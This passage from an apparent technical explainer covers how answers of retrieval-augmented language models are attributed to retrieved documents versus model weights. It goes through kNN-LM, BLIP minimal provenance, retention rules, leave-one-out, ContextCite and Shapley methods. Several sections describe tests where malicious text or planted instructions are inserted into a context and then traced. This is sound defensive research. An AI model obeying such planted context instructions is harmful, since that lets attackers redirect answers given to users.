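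Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. A closed-book run removes everything except w, whereas we would like to remove only w. Comparing a model with a copy that has had further training on the fact comes closer, though the training may change other things too. Tan and colleagues point out that retraining the model without particular training examples could establish their role, but they consider this prohibitively expensive.

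A model can store a fact in its weights and still answer from the retrieved text. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, could produce without any documents. When they altered the relevant fact in the retrieved passages, the model followed the altered passage in 191 of the 220 cases. A polynomial can't distinguish having a source from using it. This doesn't matter in a database, but a model with a date in both its weights and its context may use only one of them, which would make it more like Suzy and Billy with their rocks than like the two Peters.

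The same experiment is also a problem for the assumption that adding a source never removes an answer. If a table gains a row with the year 1887, a query made of joins and unions returns both years, but a model will often give only one. When a model knows a fact but adopts a different one from a passage, the added source has removed an answer, which no formula made only of sums and products allows. We could add a tag for absence and write w·x̄, where x is the contradicting document, but this assumes that x always overrides w and doesn't cover the case where the brochure disagrees with x. Databases have no ready answer either. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which uses provenance to enforce data policies on AI agents, cites a proof that no single way of recording provenance for a difference between tables is the most expressive, so the choice depends on the use.

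There is also no record to read. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, explain that software can't track provenance through an unknown computation, and instead reverse-engineer the answer by asking the same question about different parts of the text. (They also found that most of the tasks they tested were monotone or nearly so, which makes the analogy more useful than the last paragraph might suggest.)

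Tests like these can show which combinations of sources are sufficient, but not the coefficients or exponents. For example, the polynomials 2r² + rs and r would give the same results on every test. So even under good conditions, w + d1 + s·d2 lists the minimal witnesses but doesn't describe what the model did.

### Adding the sources at the end

Part of the difficulty comes from where a system combines the model's weights with the retrieved text. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) sort retrieval systems by this point of combination in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*. Ordinary RAG puts the documents in the input, so they pass through the whole model along with the question. RETRO feeds encoded passages into the model's inner layers. In *output interpolation*, the system makes one prediction from the model and another from the retrieved text, then averages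 them, so the two contributions are literally added together.

The best-known example is the kNN-LM, or nearest-neighbor language model, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built on a model with 247 million parameters. They first ran the model over a collection of text. At each position they stored a pair, consisting of the vector that the model computed for the preceding words and the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system computes a vector for the text so far, finds the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to it, and gives each neighbor a weight proportional to exp(−distance). Adding the weights of all neighbors with the same next word gives a probability, p_kNN. The final prediction for a word y after the text x is

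p(y | x) = λ·p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y | x)

where p_LM is the model's own prediction and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, a passage about a singer says that her first operatic performance came in 1909, as Micaela in Bizet's … The right word is "Carmen". The model alone gave it a probability of 0.167, and the neighbors gave it 0.624. Khandelwal and colleagues got their best results on Wikipedia text with λ = 0.25, which would give

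0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.156 + 0.125 = 0.281

So 55% of the final probability comes from the stored text and 45% from the model's own prediction. A single stored sentence, about operas that Mahler brought to a theater, accounts for 0.356 of the 0.624, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.356 = 0.089 to the final probability.

Even here, a source's share differs from the effect of removing it. If we deleted the Mahler sentence, the remaining neighbors' weights would be rescaled to add up to 1. If we ignore the distant neighbor that would take its place, p_kNN for "Carmen" would become (0.624 − 0.356)/(1 − 0.356) = 0.416. The total would drop by 0.052 to 0.229, although the sentence's share was 0.089.

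The split also depends on λ, which an engineer chooses. When Khandelwal and colleagues used a datastore to adapt a model to a new kind of text, a λ of 0.65 worked best. At that setting, the stored text would supply 87% of the probability of "Carmen". λ also determines whether stored text can change the model's top prediction. Suppose the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.9, but every neighbor has 1887. With λ = 0.25, 1889 keeps a probability of 0.675 and remains the top prediction. With λ = 0.65, it falls to 0.315, and 1887 becomes the top prediction. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that, for any λ above 0, the datastore helps with a word only when the word's p_kNN is higher than its p_LM.

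The model's weights compute the vectors that determine which stored sentences count as near, so the two terms do not correspond to "documents" and "weights". These learned vectors matter a great deal. Khandelwal and colleagues also mixed in an *n*-gram model, which predicts from short runs of matching words and needs no learned vectors. It lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the kNN-LM. In their main experiment, the datastore held the same Wikipedia articles that the model had trained on, so the split between the terms shows only which route the information took.

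*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations, without retrieval, recovered 55% of the benefit of retrieval. Much of what looks like a contribution from stored facts may therefore come from better use of what the weights already contain.

The additive form is still convenient for attribution. *TokenShapley* (2025) pairs each token in the source text with the model's representation of the words before it, then uses nearest-neighbor prediction over these pairs to compute Shapley values for individual tokens. But an index with an entry for every token becomes very large, which Asai and colleagues consider the main drawback of output interpolation. *MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the index with a separate network trained to imitate the retriever. The output is still a weighted average, but its second term now also comes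 from a network's weights and can no longer be traced to a source sentence.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, combine the two approaches. Their system averages the predictions of a frozen language model and two trained memory networks, with proportions that change from token to token. A separate store holds written facts as questions and answers, each with a record of its source. For every question the system finds the closest stored fact, and a gate decides whether to trust it. Writing p_core for the average and p_store for the stored answer, the prediction is

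p = (1 − α)·p_core + α·p_store

If the gate rejects the fact, α is 0 and the store has no effect on the answer. If the gate accepts it, α is 0.8 and p_store puts all its probability on the next token of the stored answer. That token is then always the most probable, so a system that picks the most probable token at each step copies the stored answer exactly. In the museum example, a stored 1887 would get a probability of at least 0.8, and a remembered 1889 could get no more than 0.2.

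For an accepted fact, this attribution is very clear. The decision to accept it is harder to attribute, because one of the gate's inputs is the probability that p_core gives to the first token of the stored answer. The weights can therefore affect whether the system uses the store.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

A more radical approach is to make w small from the start. Zhao and colleagues want the weights to hold common knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, and a database to hold specific knowledge, such as the date and place of his birth. Using a smaller model to annotate Wikipedia, they extracted 54.6 million facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value. They trained models on text with a database lookup inserted before each value. The training objective excluded the values themselves, so the models weren't trained to memorize them and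 learned to look them up instead. A 382-million-parameter model trained this way scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the percentage of correct facts in generated biographies. An ordinary model of the same design scored 14.0.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed format. Its knowledge base holds short stretches of text copied from documents, each with a link to its source. When the model produces a special marker, software uses the model's internal state at that point to search the knowledge base and inserts the best match into the text. The model then continues writing. The origin of the inserted words is therefore certain, but the model still generates the words around them from both its weights and everything in its context.

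Feldman and colleagues also blocked the marker, so the model had to answer from its weights alone. Because the model's training had discouraged it from memorizing facts, this closed-book run is about as close as anyone has come to setting w to 0. The table compares the scores of their 360-million-parameter model trained on web text with those of an ordinary model of the same size.

| Test | Ordinary model | With knowledge base | Lookups blocked |
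|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that their training moves knowledge out of the weights. The large drops support this, but the move is only partial, so w is smaller in these models but not 0. With lookups blocked, the model still completed a third of the T-REx statements correctly, and on PopQA it did almost as well as the ordinary model. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. Others presumably come from facts that the annotation missed or that the model could work out from the surrounding text.

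A fact stored only outside the weights is simple to withdraw. Both groups tested this on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget chosen facts without losing its other abilities. They deleted the relevant database entries without any further training. A statistical test then could not distinguish their models from ones that had never had those facts, and the models kept their general abilities. In the polynomial, the deletion set some variables to 0 and left no other term to supply the answer. The same deletion would not help the museum, because its model has the date in its weights.

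These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests mostly cover Wikipedia-style facts. The models' weights still control when a lookup happens. Forcing a lookup before answering raised scores by as much as 9.3 points, so the model was often trying to answer without the knowledge base when it should have used it. Feldman and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and very few from misusing a retrieved one. This helps anyone checking an answer, because a wrong fact from the knowledge base appears in the text with a link to the document it came from.

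## Finding the smallest set of passages that reproduces an answer

Nobody can write down the full polynomial for a real model's answer, but we can search for one of its terms. The search removes text from the context and repeats the question until any further cut would change the answer. The remaining text is enough to produce the answer.

Programmers have long tracked down bugs by looking for the smallest input that reproduces them. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) started with an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Using a technique called delta debugging, their software cut pieces out of the page and tested what remained. After 57 tests, only the tag that opens a drop-down menu was left. Lin and colleagues do much the same with language models in their system BLIP, using definitions adapted from database provenance.

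### Verifiable, minimal and strictly minimal

Let T be a text, Q a question, and A the answer a model gives to Q when it reads all of T. Let P be a selection of sentences from T, in their original order.

- P is a *verifiable provenance* if the same model, reading only P, gives an answer equivalent to A.
- A verifiable provenance is *minimal* if removing any one sentence changes the answer.
- It is *strictly minimal* if no smaller selection from P, of any size, is a verifiable provenance.

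Two answers are equivalent if they are identical or if a language model acting as judge finds that they mean the same thing, as with "2012" and "year 2012". The five judges that Lin and colleagues tested on 2,000 pairs of texts were right about 94% of the time.

Suppose the museum has a short visitor guide:

1. The museum opens at ten.
2. The Orrin clock came to us with the Vance bequest.
3. It is nearly three meters tall.
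4. We received the Vance bequest in 1931.
5. The café is on the ground floor.
6. Please do not use a flash.
7. Inventory: Orrin clock, acquired 1931.
8. Groups should book ahead.

A visitor asks when the museum acquired the Orrin clock. The model's weights hold nothing about this clock, so it answers 1931 from the guide. Sentence 7 alone is a verifiable provenance for that answer, and so are sentences 2 and 4 together. Both are strictly minimal because no smaller part of either reproduces the answer, although one has twice as many sentences as the other. They correspond to the minimal witnesses of a database query.

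### Pruning and refining

BLIP works in two phases. In the *prune* phase, it divides the text into equal blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. The ranking comes from a language model or from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. BLIP then adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again.

Say we divide the guide into four blocks of two sentences, and the ranking puts sentences 1–2 first and sentences 3–4 second. With the first block alone, the model can't name a year. With both blocks it answers 1931, so pruning stops and keeps sentences 1–4.

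The *refine* phase tries to delete the remaining sentences one at a time, starting from the end. Without sentence 4 the model has no year, so sentence 4 stays. Sentence 3 can go. Without sentence 2 nothing connects the clock to the bequest, so sentence 2 stays, and then sentence 1 can go. BLIP repeats the pass until nothing changes, and here the second pass deletes nothing. The result is sentences 2 and 4, after eight calls to the model. Testing every selection would have taken 256. (Working backward from the end saves money, because successive prompts start with the same words and providers charge less for text that the model has just processed.)

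For longer texts, the order of the search affects how much the model has to read. Lin and colleagues use 20 blocks. If the answer needs the top k blocks, adding them one at a time means reading 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2 blocks in total. A binary search instead starts with the top half of the ranking and halves the remaining range at each step. For 20 blocks it reads between about 19 and 67 in total, so it reads less when k is large. BLIP therefore starts by adding blocks one at a time and switches to binary search if roughly the top eight aren't enough. In the refine phase it can also delete sentences in batches of one, two, four and so on, going back to one whenever a deletion changes the answer.

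If the ranking had put the last block first, BLIP would have returned sentence 7 instead. An extension of the method searches for several minimal provenances, though it may miss some. Neither version can show whether the model relied on sentence 7 or on sentences 2 and 4 when it was given the whole guide.

A passage can also reproduce an answer without being a reason to believe it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published, and one minimal provenance is an entry in that paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year. Some questions don't suit the method at all. If a model has to average the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 by itself is a minimal provenance, because its average is also 3.

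### When adding text changes the answer

Checking that a selection of n sentences is minimal takes n tests, one for each sentence deleted. Checking that it is strictly minimal can take 2ⁿ − 2 tests, as Zeller and Hildebrandt noted for their own version of the distinction. For 20 sentences, the strict check can therefore take over a million tests instead of 20.

The check that takes less compute is enough if the task is suitably monotonic. Lin and colleagues call a task *strongly monotonic* if adding sentences from the text to a verifiable provenance always gives another verifiable provenance. A task is *weakly monotonic* if every verifiable provenance can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time, in at least one order, without changing the answer at any step.

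They prove by contradiction that in a weakly monotonic task every minimal provenance is strictly minimal. Suppose P is minimal but contains a smaller verifiable provenance P′. Weak monotonicity gives a chain of verifiable provenances that grows from P′ to P one sentence at a time. The last one before P is P with one sentence removed, and it still reproduces the answer, so P is not minimal.

The proof has a gap because the definition provides a chain from P′ to the full text, but that chain doesn't have to pass through P. Take a text of four sentences in which the only verifiable provenances are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. This task is weakly monotonic, because adding one sentence at a time takes {1} to {1, 4}, then {1, 3, 4}, then the full text, and takes {1, 2, 3} directly to the full text. Yet {1, 2, 3} is minimal and contains {1}. BLIP's sentence-by-sentence refinement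 would delete sentence 4 first and stop at {1, 2, 3}. The theorem does hold for strongly monotonic tasks, since every selection between P′ and P then reproduces the answer. It also holds if we require a chain between any two verifiable provenances when one contains the other.

Lin and colleagues used three sets of questions about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles to measure how often real tasks behave this way, though the models they used are now old. For each question they started from one minimal provenance, sampled 100 larger selections that contained it, and counted how many reproduced the answer. They also searched for a chain up to the full text, giving up after 500 tests.

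| Model | Larger selections that reproduced the answer | Questions with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 88.0% | 96.7% |

The first column is an average over selections, although it is presented as the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks. A task is not strongly monotonic if only 90 of its 100 selections reproduce the answer, so the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks could be much lower. The chains also start from only one provenance per question, while the definition covers all of them. The figures still suggest that adding text usually does not change these models' answers. The exceptions are frequent enough to matter, especially on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. On that set, 19% of the larger selections changed Gemini's answer.

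### How well BLIP works

One shortcut is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tried this on five datasets with 500 questions each, then gave the model only the sentences it had listed. On average, GPT-4o reproduced its answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65%, and Gemini just over half the time. Giving the models only the tenth of the text most similar to the question did no better overall.

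| Dataset | GPT-4o's own list | Most similar 10% of text | Size of BLIP's result | Cost of BLIP's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 65% | 78% | 3.3% of text | 1.3× |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 77% | 69% | 4.6% | 1.1× |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, two articles) | 79% | 55% | 7.9% | 1.1× |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 71% | 62% | 2.8% | 1.4× |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 76% | 49% | 11.3% | 1.2× |

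The second and third columns give the percentage of questions for which the selected text reproduced the answer. BLIP scores 100% on every dataset because it returns only text that has already passed this test. The small size of that text and the low cost of finding it are more informative. The last column compares the cost of the search with the cost of asking the question once. Finding the source roughly doubles the total cost. On the scientific papers, deleting one sentence at a time from the full text would have cost more than 100 times as much as the original question.

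The other two datasets are large tables about films and restaurants, for which the correct source rows are known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, compared with 58% to 83% for the models' own lists. This is better evidence than the 100% above, because the correct rows don't depend on what BLIP does.

Newer models may still be inaccurate when they report what influenced them. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked three Claude models to list, in order, the three features of an input that mattered most to a decision, and compared these rankings with measurements of how necessary and sufficient each feature was. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those tasks involved recommending advisors and monitoring prompts, so they don't show how well the same models would list source sentences.

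Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the evidence that BLIP found. The average rating was 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. Raters mostly complained about text that was enough for the model but left a person unsure. For example, one police record named a "reporting officer" as involved without making clear whether he had used force.

### Rules that hold for every larger set

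BLIP shows that a selection of documents reproduces the answer by itself, but not that it still does so when other documents are present. A museum would want to know this if its search returns different documents from one day to the next. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) look for sets of documents that meet this stricter condition.

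Let D be the retrieved documents, and let O be a test that returns 1 when the output has some property, such as being correct. A set R gives a *retention rule* if

O(M(t)) = 1 for every set t with R ⊆ t ⊆ D

where M(t) is the model's output when it reads the documents in t. In words, whenever the documents in R are present, the output has the property, whatever else is there. An *omission rule* is the reverse: whenever all the documents in R are absent, the output has the property. A rule is minimal if no smaller set gives one.

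The search for retention rules moves through the *lattice* of subsets, a diagram that links each subset to those with one document more or one fewer. It starts with all the documents, then tries every set with one missing, then two, and so on. A set gives a rule only if it passes the test and every set with one more document also gives a rule, so once a set fails, the search can skip all of its subsets.

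Suppose the museum switches to a model that never learned when the Eiffel Tower was finished. The key to the exhibition codes stays in the system prompt, and the search covers the brochure, the catalogue entry and a page of opening hours. The model answers 1889 when given all three documents or any two of them. Given only one, it answers 1889 with the brochure or the catalogue entry, but not with the opening hours. So the answer 1889 has two minimal retention rules, one naming the brochure and the other the catalogue entry.

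Now suppose the brochure has the misprint 1887 and the model follows it. The catalogue entry no longer gives a retention rule for 1889, because adding the brochure changes the answer. For the answer 1887, BLIP would identify the brochure. The rules also identify it, and they show that the answer is never 1887 when the brochure is absent. The museum could therefore remove the mistake by withdrawing the brochure, at least with these documents.

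This certainty requires many model calls, since ten documents have 1,024 subsets. On 50 HotpotQA questions with ten documents each, Rorseth and colleagues needed about 500 calls to GPT-5 Mini to find all the retention rules for correct answers and about 250 to find the omission rules for incorrect ones. They consider ten documents a practical upper limit.

The researchers then compared the rules with what the questions were supposed to require. Each HotpotQA question comes with two documents labeled as necessary, and they added three irrelevant ones. If a model needed both labeled documents, every retention rule would include both. The search found nearly all the expected rules for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also found many others, in which a model answered correctly with one or both of the labeled documents missing. Taking a majority vote over ten answers made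 almost no difference.

Some of the extra rules came from flaws in the dataset. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, some supposedly irrelevant documents mention Beastie Boys songs from before The Shins existed. In other cases, the models guessed correctly despite instructions to answer "N/A" if the sources weren't enough. Rorseth and colleagues suspect the models had trained on the same Wikipedia articles. The researchers count these rules as errors, but many accurately describe models that didn't need the documents.

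### Testing the empty set

Delta debugging assumes that an empty input does not cause the failure. This is a safe assumption for a browser, which doesn't crash on a blank page, but a language model may give the same answer with no documents. The empty set is then a verifiable provenance, and the only strictly minimal one, because every other set contains it. The correct result for the museum's original model and the answer 1889 is an empty list, because the model needed no passage.

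BLIP can return an empty list, but it tests the empty text only when a deletion would leave nothing, and it may stop before then. Suppose two sentences are left, and the model answers correctly with both. With only one, it treats the text as incomplete and declines to answer. With neither, it answers from memory. BLIP would stop at two sentences and report them as the source, although the model didn't need either. One short closed-book call at the start would catch this. Lin and colleagues don't report making such a call, or how often their search ended with an empty list.

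GPT-4o-mini, the main model in the BLIP experiments, may have answered questions without needing the passages fairly often. *Hi-Q* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions that take several steps, reports that the same model gave exactly the right answer to 29.4% of a sample of HotpotQA questions when given no documents.

Rorseth and colleagues don't test the empty set. When there are no sources, their software returns "N/A" without calling the model. The rule that omitting every document makes the answer wrong therefore holds whatever the model would have answered, and the search can never report that no document was needed. With the museum's original model, it would list the brochure, the catalogue entry and the opening hours as three separate minimal rules for 1889. Someone who saw the opening hours in that list might guess that the date came from the weights. The group's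 earlier tool did include this test. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that starts with the model's answer without any documents and looks for the smallest set of documents that changes it to a chosen answer.

The result of an empty-set test also depends on the instructions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested GPT-5 Mini without retrieved text under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the model appeared to have no knowledge of the answers, but when asked for its best guess, it scored 0.67 on questions from HotpotQA. A model that declines to answer without documents may still hold the answer in its weights, and may use it once a document prompts it to answer.

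If the empty set does not reproduce the answer, at least one passage was needed, but the weights may still have supplied part of the content. Suppose the guide says only that a clockmaker built the Orrin clock in the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and a visitor asks when the clock was built. The museum's original model answers 1889. It can't answer without the passage, so both methods would identify the passage as the source, even though the year itself came from the weights. In the polynomial notation, the answer is w·d, where d is the guide. Every test includes w, so neither search can detect its contribution. If the weights had supplied the wrong year, both methods would still identify the guide's sentence as the source, although that sentence contains no error.

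Stronger models probably do this more. *Hi-Q* found that GPT-5 correctly answered 25.0% of questions from MuSiQue, a harder dataset, without documents, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5 broke a question into steps, it often filled in a linking name that the system had never retrieved.

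## Scoring documents by removing them

*Context attribution* methods score each passage, usually by measuring how much less likely the answer becomes when the passage is removed. A search for a minimal set, by contrast, only determines whether each passage belongs to the set.

Software gives the model the shortened context followed by the original answer and records the probability the model assigns to that answer, so the model doesn't have to write a new one. This can detect a drop in probability too small to change a word of the output. But commercial services typically don't expose these probabilities, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

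### Leave-one-out

The simplest score compares the full context with the context minus one source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it as

score(d) = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without d, X)

where Y is the response, C the context and X the question.

Suppose the museum now uses a model that never learned when the Eiffel Tower was finished, and somebody has deleted the key to the exhibition codes from the system prompt. Only the brochure now gives the year. The model assigns the answer 1889 a probability of 0.9 with the brochure and 0.1 without it, so the brochure scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.2. The catalogue entry scores 0 because removing it doesn't change the probability.

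If the museum restores the key, the catalogue entry also gives the year. Removing either document leaves the probability at 0.9, so both now score 0.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by planting malicious text at five places in a context, where any one copy was usually enough to produce the attacker's answer. The study then used several methods to select the five passages most responsible for the answer. Across six datasets, only 17% to 34% of the passages selected by leave-one-out were malicious. The same problem occurs with ordinary documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents with images, in which a fact may appear in both a paragraph and a chart. For 41% to 56% of the questions with such a copy, masking the labeled region did not change the answer, but masking every copy did.

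### ContextCite

*ContextCite* removes many sources at once, at random. It has three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it, and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this many times (the researchers tested 32 to 256).
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from the list of sources kept.
3. Use the linear model's weights as the scores. (These are regression weights, unrelated to the weights of the language model.)

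Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which suits a linear model badly, so the method first converts each one to log-odds, g = ln(p/(1 − p)). Let vᵢ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which sources run i kept. The method then chooses the scores w and a constant b to minimize

(1/2n) × Σ (gᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

where n is the number of runs. The first part penalizes bad predictions. The second, known as a LASSO penalty, penalizes large scores and sets small ones to exactly 0.

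With only two documents, we can try all four combinations.

| Documents kept | Probability without the key | Log-odds | Probability with the key | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| Catalogue entry | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Brochure | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

If we ignore the penalty, the best fit without the key is −2.2 + 4.4 × brochure, which is exact. With the key, it is −1.1 + 2.2 × brochure + 2.2 × catalogue entry. The two documents share the credit equally, whereas leave-one-out gave them none. But the fit is poor, because in a linear model the second document has to add as much as the first. It predicts a probability of 25% with neither document, 75% with one and 96% with both, when the true values are 10%, 90% and 90%.

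If the runs cover all combinations evenly and there is no penalty, each score equals the causal effect used for databases, measured in log-odds.

Real contexts are longer, but the penalty keeps the number of runs manageable. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences because only two mattered much. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Even so, 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer.

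The method works well when a single source is responsible and neither the weights nor another document could replace it, as with a planted instruction. In 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama 3 8B, the method ranked the planted instruction first 90 times. The linear fit will probably fail when many sources contain the same information, according to *ContextCite*, which recommends checking the fit's predictions on runs that weren't used for fitting.

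The test can miss a source when one part of an answer follows from another. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the test may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first, which stays in place during the test. Removing a sentence from the retrieved text can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to a different person.

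### Shapley values for retrieved documents

The Shapley value averages a document's effect over all the orders in which the documents could be added. Using log-probabilities, the value is 2.2 for the brochure and 0 for the catalogue entry when there is no key, and 1.1 for each when there is a key.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether estimates from 32, 64 or 100 runs come close to the exact Shapley values. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets and gave three small open models ten documents per question, few enough to run all 1,024 subsets.

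ContextCite and a similar method, Kernel SHAP, came closest. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but it gives more influence to very small and very large sets of documents, so that the linear model's coefficients estimate Shapley values. With ten documents, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. After 100 runs, both methods' scores correlated above 0.95 with the exact values. Agreement on the order of the documents was weaker. On one dataset it was a little above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which means about four in five pairs of documents were in the right order.

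Nematov and colleagues also looked for the group of documents that made the answer least likely when removed together, and checked how much of that group each method had ranked at the top. The table gives the range across the three models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Runs per question | Share of the top 2 found | Share of the top 5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1,024 | 73–80% | 74–78% |
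| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 75–79% | 75–76% |
| ContextCite | 100 | 75–82% | 73–77% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 70–73% | 68–69% |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 57–62% | 59–61% |
| Random choice | 0 | 20% | 50% |

Runs beyond about the first 100 improved the results very little. Leave-one-out was not much better than chance at finding the top five documents. Even the exact Shapley value missed about a quarter of the documents, because one number per document can't describe how documents interact.

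To study these interactions, the researchers wrote questions about invented places, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. When two documents gave the same fact in different words, the first one got the higher score, and swapping them reversed the result. In the example they print, the model's answer used the wording of whichever document came first. This probably explains the bias, since the score measures the probability of that exact wording.

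Other questions needed two documents in sequence, one naming a planet's most popular actor and the other giving that actor's salary, but every method gave most of the credit to the document with the salary. Nematov and colleagues also couldn't distinguish duplicate documents from complementary ones by these values alone, the same weakness the Shapley value had with sums and products.

They suggest that Shapley's conditions don't hold here because the documents interact, which seems mistaken. The conditions concern how credit is divided, and the Shapley value meets them whether or not the documents interact. But it can't show the interaction. This matters in practice because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

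### Cheaper ways to get the scores

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. Shortened contexts begin with the same text as the full one, so AttriBoT can reuse the model's calculations for that part. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. The largest speedup comes from calculating the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these methods made scoring more than 300 times as fast.

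However, the small model has different weights, so it may need a passage for a fact that the large model can supply from its own. It would then give the passage a high score when the large model would not. The correlations suggest that this was uncommon on HotpotQA, but the small model's scores are still a poor shortcut for finding out what the large model's weights stored.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores, assuming the model's behavior is stable in a certain sense. The number of runs it needs depends on the error allowed, not on the number of sources.

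TracLLM searches for the most influential passages by scoring them in groups. To find five passages among 200, it can begin with eight groups of 25, calculate a Shapley value for each group, and keep the five with the highest values. It then splits those groups in half and repeats the scoring until each group contains one passage. With 20 random orders per round, this takes at most about 1,200 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages individually, and the later runs use much shorter contexts. In Wang and colleagues' tests on stories averaging 18,000 words, TracLLM took 645 seconds per answer, while ordinary Shapley estimates of similar accuracy took 4,280. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes hundreds of seconds as still too slow and uses the model's attention weights instead.

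TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of a passage's effects across the different orders, because a passage that completes an answer in some orders may add nothing in others. In the museum example with the key restored, this would raise both documents' scores from 1.1 to 2.2. The scores would no longer add up to the total, but neither document would look less important because of the other.

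A much faster method gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the answer. In the five-passage test on the same stories, it took 5.4 seconds, and 95% of the passages it flagged were malicious. But it misses passages that work only in combination. When Wang and colleagues split an attack between two such passages, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. Leave-one-out has a different weakness, because it misses a passage when the remaining ones are enough to produce the same answer.

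### When the weights already hold the content

Averaging helps with duplicate documents because some runs leave out the duplicate, but every run includes the weights. If the museum goes back to its original model, which gives 1889 a probability of 0.9 whichever documents are in its context, every method scores every document 0.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
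| New model, no key | 2.2 and 0 | 2.2 and 0 | 4.4 and 0 |
| New model, with the key | 0 and 0 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| Original model | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Each cell gives the brochure's score and then the catalogue entry's.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what the weights held. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) on cybersecurity texts and kept the original models for comparison. On multiple-choice questions without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

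Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 of these questions. Each comes with six text segments, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection left out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o picked the most relevant segments and joined them into one readable document, with markers showing where each segment came from. The researchers then scored the segments with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, and evaluated the scores with four measures.

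The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) checks the original model's highest-scoring segments. Let G be the accuracy that the full context adds to a closed-book run. Then

- utility = (accuracy with only the top segments − closed-book accuracy) / G
- removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top segments) / G
- BCS = √(utility × removal impact)

TracLLM usually did best. With Qwen3 32B, its top three segments alone gave the whole benefit of the context, a utility of 1.00. Their removal impact was only 0.44, because the other three segments could often make up for them.

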